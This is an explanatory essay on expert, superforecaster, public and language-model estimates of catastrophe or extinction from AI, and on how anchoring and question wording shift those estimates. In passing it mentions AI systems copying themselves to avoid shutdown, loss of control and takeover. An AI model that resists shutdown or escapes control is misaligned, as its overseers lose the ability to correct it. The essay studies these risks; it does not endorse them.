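*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a *Delphi* study, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the group answered and then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. They gave 18 of these more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results if nobody did more to reduce them, according to the University of Queensland (2026). With practical countermeasures, the number fell to five. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems acquiring dangerous capabilities, followed by 21% for cyberattacks and AI-enabled weapons (NDTV Profit, *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*).

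These numbers look far worse than those from other studies, mostly because the panel used a much lower threshold. It counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or destroyed democracy and civil rights on a large scale. In the forecasting studies, a global catastrophe has to kill about 800 million people. Civilisation has survived many events that meet the panel's definition, including Hurricane Katrina, which cost more than $100 billion.

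The 24 figures also can't be added up or combined as if they were independent, because a single cyberattack by a misaligned system could count under several headings. Treating eighteen risks of 10% each as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. The study is useful for ranking dangers and for showing how much the experts thought countermeasures would help, but it provides very little evidence about survival to 2075.

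### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 to get more than quick answers from forecasters. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the other half were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological risks or existential risk in general. They forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, and then worked in mixed teams. They wrote out their reasons and could win money for persuading others.

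Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the Forecasting Research Institute also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that those who did this best gave lower probabilities of disaster from every cause. That may mean that better forecasters think disaster less likely, or only that participants who knew that most forecasts were low moved their own towards them.

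The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups differed most over AI. The table shows the median forecasts for extinction caused by AI, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000. The last column shows how much each median could have varied by chance, given the small size of the group.

| Group | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 95% confidence interval |
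|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Experts on AI | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1–4% |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The superforecasters put the chance of a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, at 2.1%, and the AI experts put it at 12% (Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes these figures from *The Economist*). The superforecasters' estimates therefore imply that about one in five or six such catastrophes would kill nearly everyone, and the AI experts' estimates imply that one in four would.

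Specialists in nuclear weapons and disease had no special knowledge of AI, but their median was much closer to that of the AI experts than to that of the superforecasters (third row of the table). This casts doubt on the common explanation that the gap exists because AI experts know more about AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, which suggests that a general view of how fragile the world is explains part of the difference.

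The superforecasters' often-quoted 0.38% estimate of the chance of extinction from AI also depends partly on a view of timing that superforecasters no longer hold. In 2022 they gave AGI only about a one in five chance of arriving by 2050, judged by whether Nick Bostrom publicly agreed that it had. In a closing survey, their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 0.225% to 1% when they were told to assume that AGI or something equally transformative would arrive by 2070. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel now put the median date for AGI at 2047, assuming it arrives this century.

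Estimates also varied enormously within each group. The highest estimate from a superforecaster was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Among experts and superforecasters together, excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%. Nearly all the AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. The eightfold gap between the two groups' medians is small by comparison, so you can't infer much about someone's estimate from whether they are an AI expert or a superforecaster.

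Months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Some participants blame the format. They had to argue about 59 questions in comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and could wait more than a week for a reply. One recalled that many superforecasters saw the recent progress in AI as another round of hype, and that he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so even among participants who followed AI closely, most had not yet used the systems they were arguing about.

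### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The Institute tested some of these explanations in the smaller study, which ran in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 domain experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The worried group's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said their small changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard.

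The Forecasting Research Institute considered four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that participants had not engaged properly or had misunderstood one another. The evidence against this is that participants put in long hours and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Perhaps the two groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or roughly one percentage point. The sceptics gave little weight to theory but said they would respond to demonstrations of harmful power-seeking or of new lethal technology,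 whereas the worried group cared more about progress in alignment research. The attack on Hugging Face is closer to what the sceptics had asked for than anything that existed in 2023, though the agents were not seeking power.

Expectations about the more distant future explained much more of the disagreement. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the world was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that led to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These are nearly the same disputes that divide MIRI from Narayanan and Kapoor.

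The two groups started from different reference classes. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Eight weeks of argument about AI did not give either group a reason to change its starting point.

The Institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the figures of 20% and 0.12% don't measure how common either view is. It found the worried participants through the staff of a foundation that funds work on AI risk and through the *effective altruism* community, a movement that treats AI as one of the world's most pressing problems. The study is much better evidence about why people disagree than about who is right.

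### The expert panel in 2026

The most recent figures come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to directly cause a global catastrophe in each of two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

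The median expert gave such a catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would be more dangerous because it would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether harm would ever reach the threshold, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

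Insider.gr, citing Bloomberg, gives medians that assume nothing about the speed of progress: 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 for the experts, and 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4% for the superforecasters. An expert who accepted both scenario figures for 2100, and thought only those two scenarios possible, would reach 5% by giving the rapid scenario a three-in-eight chance. The higher figures are therefore more relevant for anyone who expects 2030 to look like the rapid scenario. Both groups answered before the break-in at Hugging Face and before METR's study of Anthropic's pace.

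The superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public. The superforecasters' estimate for catastrophe is lower because they doubt that a disaster would grow from dozens of deaths to hundreds of millions.

The panel also estimated how much of the total risk comes from AI. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI, which leaves about 5% for everything else. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%. The 2% risk from AI then implies a total of nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. These remainders are only approximate, because the medians come from different people, but they suggest that the typical expert doesn't expect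 rapid AI progress to make the world much safer from war and disease, which is one of the main benefits Bostrom hopes for from superintelligence.

### The results converted to 2075

None of these studies asked about 2075, but a figure for that year follows from the ones for 2050 and 2100 if the hazard rate is constant between them. The chance of getting through the 25 years to the end of 2075 is then the same as the chance of getting through the next 25. For experts under rapid progress, who gave 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, the risk by the end of 2075 is

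$$1 - \sqrt{(1-0.05)(1-0.10)} = 0.075$$

or about 7.5%. The last three rows of the table come from studies that gave only one date, so they assume a constant hazard from the time of the survey.

| Who answered | What AI causes | By 2050 | By 2100 | Converted to 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.2% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 1.1% | 3% | 2.1% |
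| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | Catastrophe (over 10% die) | 0.88% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Catastrophe (over 10% die) | 2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | Catastrophe (over 10% die) | 1% | 2% | 1.5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | Catastrophe (over 10% die) | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | – | 5% (by 2123) | 2.6% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | – | 0.12% | 0.08% |
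| Worried experts, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | – | 20% | 14% |

This method assumes a constant hazard, which is probably wrong because much of the danger from AI is concentrated around the transition. The error is limited where a study gave estimates for dates on either side of 2075, because the risk by 2075 must lie between them. For experts under rapid progress, that range is 5% to 10%. For the tournament's superforecasters, it is 0.03% to 0.38%, so the 0.2% estimate for them is much less secure.

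The true figures may be a little higher than the converted ones. Under rapid progress, the experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk of about 0.2% until 2050 and half that afterwards. If the risk fell gradually, more than half of what remained after 2050 would come before 2075. The conversion is less accurate for the single-date rows. The worried experts expect AI to take over the leading role around 2045, so most of their 20% probably comes before 2075, while the sceptics' date of 2450 suggests that most of their risk comes later. The gap between the two groups for 2075 is therefore probably wider than the table shows.

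Extinction and catastrophe also need to be treated separately. The tournament's medians imply that between 18% and 25% of AI catastrophes would lead to extinction. At that rate, the LEAP experts' 3.5% chance of catastrophe would correspond to a 0.6% to 0.9% chance of extinction, and their 7.5% chance would correspond to between 1.4% and 1.9%. If mass death were the only way civilisation could fail, the chance of failure would lie somewhere between the chances of extinction and catastrophe. But none of the LEAP figures for catastrophe include a loss of control in which few people die, which is one of the main dangers on the strict reading of survival.

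### Public estimates by people in the field

Publicly reported estimates are usually much higher. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also lists Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, Elon Musk's estimate of up to 20%, and a 25% chance from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that things go "really, really badly". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that month, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control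 very soon, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

Hubinger's estimate is the easiest to compare with the surveys because it has a date and a definite outcome. Extinction is permanent, so a chance of more than 10% by 2036 is also more than 10% by 2075. That is about five times the converted figure for the tournament's AI experts, and higher than the LEAP experts' figure for a much less severe disaster if progress is rapid. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Hubinger as saying that "the risk from present models is low", so his 10% must depend on much more capable systems arriving within ten years. Axios gives no time limit for Hinton's range, so it can't be converted. If he meant the whole future, his estimate for 2075 could be well below 10%.

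The heads of AI companies see unreleased models and internal results, which is a good reason to take their views on capabilities seriously. Outsiders have sometimes changed their minds after seeing such evidence, as METR did about the pace of research at Anthropic. Inside access gives company leaders less of an advantage over a panel in judging whether governments would step in, or whether an AI could reach every isolated community, and a forecast of extinction depends on both. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. However, forecasters have recently tended to underestimate progress in AI, so the company leaders may be closer to the truth about timing.

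Axios suggests that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty. Someone who says 10% in that sense has not ruled out 2% or 40%, so it would be wrong to treat the figures from Hubinger, Hinton and Nanda as three measurements that agree. Their estimates are also not independent, because they read the same papers and know one another's numbers.

### Who chooses to answer

News coverage also favours high estimates of the risk. The resignation letter that set off the September debate had over 110 million views on X. A researcher who thinks the risk is one in a thousand has no reason to resign, and would not make the news by stating that estimate.

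Surveys have a milder version of the same problem, as two of them show. In AI Impacts' survey, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that three-quarters of a group asked almost the same question gave more than 10%. This group had chosen to take part in a forecasting survey about AI, and most were junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI by 2040.

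Estimates are higher still among people who work on the problem full time. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* found that 59 people at a summit on existential security gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. A reader of the survey pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety. People concerned mainly with the harm AI does now usually call themselves AI ethicists, and would probably not attend a summit on existential security.

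Selection also affected the 2022 tournament. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and only the half of the experts most willing to spend months arguing about extinction stayed until the end. Superforecasters are also a selected group, having earned the title by forecasting events up to about two years ahead, mostly in politics and economics, where it is often right to expect little change. That habit would mislead them if AI transformed the world within a few decades. Some critics refuse to give a probability because they think nobody has grounds for one, so their doubts don't lower the median estimates.

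If worried people are more likely to study AI risk, that doesn't make them wrong. Seismologists take earthquakes more seriously than most people do, and this doesn't discredit them. The eight-week study offers a little evidence on whether studying AI risk makes people worried or worried people choose to study it. Dozens of hours of reading and argument barely moved the sceptics and left the worried group slightly less worried. But the 22 participants already held firm views, so the study is a poor test of what would happen to someone with none.

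A forecaster who can't tell which group to believe can average their converted figures for 2075, 0.08% for the sceptics and 14% for the worried experts, weighting each by how likely that group is to be right. If the two groups are equally likely to be right, the average is about 7%. If the sceptics are nine times as likely to be right, it is 1.5%. To get below 0.2%, the forecaster would have to give the worried experts less than a 1% chance of being right, and nothing in the surveys or tournaments justifies that much confidence in the sceptics.

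## How anchoring and question wording move the answers

The sceptics' 0.08% and the worried experts' 14% might have been different if the questions had been worded another way. Psychologists have found that irrelevant details, such as a number people saw first, shift their estimates. These effects tend to be larger when people know little about the subject, and nobody has experience of human extinction.

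### How an irrelevant number changes an estimate

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described the best-known anchoring experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked each participant whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

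This pull of an earlier number on a later estimate is called *anchoring*. Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the number and adjust, but stop too soon. Someone coming down from 65 stops at the top of the range they find plausible, and someone going up from 10 stops at the bottom. The psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler later proposed another mechanism. Asking yourself whether the answer could be 65% brings to mind reasons for a high figure, which are still in your mind when you make your own estimate. Adjusting for longer should help if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, overcoming the anchor also requires looking deliberately for reasons why it is wrong.

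Professional experience doesn't remove the effect. In one German experiment, lawyers and judges rolled a pair of loaded dice before recommending a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of three recommended about five months on average, and those who rolled nine recommended about eight.

Anchoring can also distort estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on drawing marbles from bags, replacing the marble each time. Most preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red to betting on one red marble from a bag that was half red, although the first bet wins only 48% of the time. They also preferred the half-red bag to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which wins 52% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people anchor on the 90% or the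 10% and adjust too little. Someone who does the same with AI will overestimate the chance of a disaster that needs many likely steps, and underestimate the chance of one that could happen by any of several unlikely routes.

### When it is right to start from a number

Good forecasters also start from a number and adjust, but they choose one that is informative about the outcome, such as a relevant base rate. The wheel's 65 was uninformative because it did not depend on the number of African countries.

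Other people's estimates are harder to classify. A colleague's estimate of 10% is useful if she knows something you don't, but much less useful if she took it from a book. Five colleagues who took it from the same book give you no more evidence than one.

The same doubt applies to base rates for AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents are no evidence about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. If so, a forecaster who starts from the extinction rate of large animals is anchoring on something little better than a random number. The objection is too strong, because extinctions do show what can happen to species that share a planet with a more capable one. But it is a good reason not to stay close to any single base rate. A forecaster who refuses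 to use a base rate will still anchor on some number, quite possibly one from a headline.

### Percentages and odds

In a survey run alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates to give the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. The median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to those of the tournament's participants.

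The Institute then asked the same people to answer again by completing the phrase "1 in X". It first gave them ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning during one's life, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. Some later accounts mistakenly give 1 in 30 million as the figure for all causes.

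The Institute changed both the format and the examples, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Most of the examples it has described are very unlikely events, which may have worked as anchors. *80,000 Hours' Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the Institute's research director, describes a follow-up in which the researchers removed the lowest examples. Several people then chose the lowest remaining number. They may judge small probabilities poorly, or they may only have wanted to say that the risk was very low. To separate the effects of format and examples, researchers could give some people odds without examples and others percentages with examples. They could also use likelier examples, such as rolling a five on a die.

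Some people who answer 1% may mean "almost certainly not" rather than one in a hundred. Most people who answer in percentages use whole numbers, so 1% is the lowest answer available to them other than zero. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research group that polls Americans about AI, reports that about 1% was the most common answer in its earlier survey on extinction from AI, although the median was about 15%.

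Karger gives another example of how loosely people attach numbers to words. When a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist and gave a figure of about 15%.

The lower figures in the experiment aren't necessarily more accurate. If the chance of extinction from any cause were 1 in 15 million over the 78 years to 2100, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years. The median human-like species in the fossil record lasted about 620,000 years, without the added risk of nuclear weapons, so that estimate is almost certainly far too low. No similar check exists for the AI figure of 1 in 30 million, but a forecaster would need an extremely reliable argument to justify it.

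Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why. A calculation gives the chance of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability of disaster is

$$P(\text{disaster}) = P(\text{disaster} \mid A)\,P(A) + P(\text{disaster} \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose an argument gives a risk of 1 in 30 million, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the risk is 1% when the argument is flawed, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 300 times the original estimate.

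The Institute had not tried the second form of the question on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview. The effect is probably smaller for them, since most of the experts had already thought about AI risk and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. But even a much smaller effect could matter. If the new format divided the AI experts' estimate by a number a thousand times smaller than it did for the public, their 3% would become 0.005%. The experiment is a strong reason to ignore the public's 2%, and it is also a reason to doubt the experts' 3%, though a weaker one.

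### Words and answer boxes

People's answers also depend on whether they choose a phrase or write a number. In an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, about 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI in the next ten years was "not at all likely". When the group instead asked for the percentage chance by 2100, the median was 15% and the mean 26%, according to *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*. The longer period explains some of the difference, but 46% of people in the earlier survey still chose "not at all likely" when asked about the next 50 years.

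| Who answered | Form of the question on extinction from AI | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | Choice of words, next 10 years | "Not at all likely" |
| US adults | Percentage, by 2100 | 15% |
| College graduates | Percentage, by 2100 | 2% |
| The same graduates | "1 in X" after examples, by 2100 | 1 in 30 million |

The answer options in a survey can suggest what counts as normal. In the 1980s, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. When most of the options were below two and a half hours, 16% of people reported watching more than that. When most were above two and a half hours, 38% did.

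This is one problem with the survey at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then took questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and questions from the audience. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event. The main question was AI Impacts' question about extinction or severe disempowerment, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

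*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares) reports that the median answer moved from the 40–60% box to the 60–80% box. The mean, calculated from box midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median overstates the change because moving up one box in that part of the scale adds 20 points. Of the respondents, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

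AI researchers had given a median of 5% to nearly the same question. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with an alarming title, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The instruction about unimpeded companies would also have raised the answers. The answer boxes may have raised them further, because the middle one of the seven was 40–60% and the lowest covered everything under 5%, even one in a million.

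The study is better evidence about who changes their mind. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject beforehand raised their estimates and none lowered them, whereas none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. Some of the newcomers may have found the arguments convincing, and others may have felt they ought to give a higher number after hearing the speaker. The sceptics and worried experts who argued for eight weeks barely changed their estimates, so the first case people hear may influence their estimate far more than later ones.

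### Dates, deaths and named causes

The probability of an event should rise with the time allowed for it, but many people's estimates hardly change. Tetlock and Gardner describe a test of this in *Superforecasting* (2015). Researchers asked some forecasters how likely the Syrian government was to fall within three months and asked others about six months. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%, and the latter is close to the 28% implied by a constant risk of 15% every three months.

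The graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey showed the same weakness. Their median for extinction through nuclear war was 1% by 2030, still 1% by 2050, and 2% by 2100. At a constant annual risk, 1% in the first eight years would become 3.5% by 2050 and about 9% by 2100. AI researchers also gave a median of 5% whether the question covered the next hundred years or had no time limit. They may think nearly all the danger will come within a century, but the two groups may also have given the number that felt right for "AI causes extinction" without paying much attention to the date. In that case, converting their 5% into 2.6% by 2075 makes it look more precise than it is.

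People can be just as insensitive to scale. In a study from the 1990s, people said they would pay an average of about $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The study measured willingness to pay rather than judgments of probability, but forecasts of disaster may have a similar problem. In the published highlights of Karger's interview, the tournament's experts gave a median 20% chance to a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and 6% to extinction. By these medians, three in ten such catastrophes would kill almost everyone, compared with one in nine by the superforecasters' medians of 9% and 1%. The experts' ratio is surprisingly high because the last survivors would be the hardest to kill, though the experts may have good reasons for it.

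An outcome also seems more likely when someone lists the ways it could happen. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with *support theory*, which holds that people judge a description of an event by how much evidence it brings to mind, so a more detailed description can get a higher probability. They asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen American death was from natural causes, and the students said 58%. Other students, asked about heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, gave 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

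People also forget causes that are missing from a list. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a *fault tree*, a diagram of everything that might stop a car from starting. People assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without several of the main branches. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to 47%, but people gave it only 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake.

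A forecaster who lists ten ways AI could end civilisation will probably give a higher total probability of that outcome than one who considers the question as a whole. Someone who lists ten ways civilisation could be saved will probably become more optimistic. Splitting a disaster into steps that must all happen tends to lower the estimate of its probability, as in the multiple-stage fallacy.

Support theory may explain why the median in AI Impacts' survey was higher for humans failing to control AI (10%) than for extinction from AI in general (5%). The gap may also come from people's preference for round numbers. Few people answer 7%, so the median tends to jump between 5% and 10%. If 49% of a group answer 5% or less and everyone else answers 10% or more, the median is 10%. If 2% of the group then switch from 10% to 5%, the median falls to 5%. The gap between the two medians may therefore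 reflect only a small difference in opinion.

Wording had a larger effect on dates in the same survey, where the researchers expected full automation of labour 69 years later than machines that outperform people at every task. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer together. The researchers may, for example, have imagined a laboratory demonstration when asked about tasks and an economy without workers when asked about labour.

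### Language models and the 10% figure

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (November 2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question.

The agreement among the 241 models is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent forecasters would be, because the models learned from much of the same text. They referred to surveys, polls, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk thinks that the models are probably repeating something like an average of what people have written, and that their alignment training also shapes the answer.

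Some patterns in the answers are harder to explain in this way. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Models told to reason for longer gave nearly the same estimate but a higher upper limit. The higher estimates from capable models might reflect real information about what AI can do, or only more training on the literature about AI risk. Kauk suggests testing whether the answers persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. Until someone runs that test, the 10% should add almost nothing to a forecast that already takes the experts into account.

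People may be anchoring on 10% too. Toby Ord put the risk from AI at one in ten in 2020, and Hinton, Hubinger and Nanda have since given estimates at or just above 10%. Karger recalls that an expert in the tournament based forecasts on Ord's book, and a superforecaster replied that the book was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Chatbots asked about the risk will now probably give a figure near 10% as well, and users may repeat it in text that later models learn from.

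The idea that 10% has become an anchor is still a conjecture. Hinton and the others could have reached similar figures because they know the same facts. Large groups of experts have also mostly given medians below 10%, and AI researchers' answers are spread very widely, which would be surprising if they were strongly anchored to one number. Researchers could test the idea by showing Ord's estimate to a random half of the participants before asking for theirs. If the anchor is real, the agreement among well-known estimates is weaker evidence, but the true risk could still be above or below 10%.

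### How to get a better answer

The simplest protection against anchoring is to write down an estimate before seeing anyone else's. The tournament's participants made their first forecasts in private, although the background material included any earlier expert estimates. The AI experts began at 6% for extinction caused by AI and ended at 3%, while the superforecasters went from 0.5% to 0.38%. Without the private forecasts, nobody would know how far the experts had moved. Someone who has already read published estimates can instead list reasons why the risk might be ten times higher than their first number, and then reasons why it might be ten times lower.

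It also helps to express the estimate in more than one format, because a forecaster who is comfortable with 3% but not with 30,000 in a million hasn't yet settled on an estimate. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis (2023)* reports that people generally find "1 in 20" more worrying than "5%", and recommends giving both. It also advises against comparing risks written as "1 in X" with different values of X, because larger values of X mean smaller risks. A common denominator avoids this problem. The superforecasters' 0.38% is 3,800 in a million, the AI experts' 3% is 30,000 in a million, and 1 in 30 million is about 0.03 in a million.

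Comparisons with known risks can help people judge small probabilities. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Karger doesn't yet know whether such comparisons usually help. In a post on their research plans, Avital Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute write that people tend to ignore very unlikely events until someone asks about them, and then to overrate them. The Institute plans to ask people whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one. The comparisons should include fairly likely events, such as an American's lifetime risk of dying in a car crash (about 1 in 100), or they will lower people's answers, as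 the public survey's examples may have done.

A forecaster can check for insensitivity to dates by giving separate figures for 2050, 2075 and 2100 and working out the yearly risk they imply. They can allow for the effect of named causes by listing the routes to survival as carefully as the routes to disaster and making sure the two totals add up to 100%.

Starting from several base rates is also safer than starting from one. Freitas-Groff found that different ways of using past cases gave starting points from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction caused by AI by 2070. A forecaster can adjust each starting point for evidence specific to AI and give more weight to the ones that fit AI best. If the results are still far apart, the forecaster should report the range along with any single figure.

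## How accurate long-range forecasts have been, and what markets add

Hardly anyone has a track record of forecasting decades ahead, so it is unclear whether anyone can forecast 49 years ahead. Few people wrote down precise long-range forecasts, and even fewer went back to check them.

### Bombs and borders over 25 years

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provides the most useful record. It scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Some were specialists in the subject and the rest were well-educated generalists. They estimated how likely countries such as Pakistan, Iran and Sweden were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also considered 40 possible secessions and border changes.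 They spent about a minute on each country.

Tetlock and colleagues used the *Brier score*, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives 90% to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, the specialists averaged 0.034 and the generalists 0.057. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists, so the specialists were not simply predicting proliferation more often. On borders, the specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092). Both groups did worse at longer horizons, and errors grew two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

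One likely reason for the difference is that building a bomb takes years of preparation that specialists can follow, whereas a border can move after a sudden war or the fall of a government. Forecasters can similarly track chips, data centres and test scores to help predict when powerful AI will arrive, but they have nothing comparable to track for how a superintelligence would treat people.

The study shows that some 25-year forecasts contain information. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, found that at 25 years, specialists ranked a country that went nuclear above one that didn't in 97% of pairs, and generalists did so in 89%. The paper suggests that these scores were high partly because the questions were easy. Tetlock and colleagues had deliberately chosen subjects that change slowly, and they warn that the samples were small and the period was calm.

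The study also can't show whether anyone is good at judging small probabilities. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10%, with instructions to round anything nearer to zero than to 10% down to zero, and 65% of their answers were zeros. The 2022 tournament's forecasts of 0.38% and 3% for extinction caused by AI would both have been entered as zero. It would take a great many questions to tell from the outcomes which of two such forecasts was more accurate. Even if 100 independent events each had a 3% chance of happening, there would be a 5% chance that none of them did.

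The 1997 group also forecast the use of a nuclear weapon in combat, up to a century ahead. The table gives their average answers.

| Nuclear weapon used in combat by | Proliferation specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5% | 13% |
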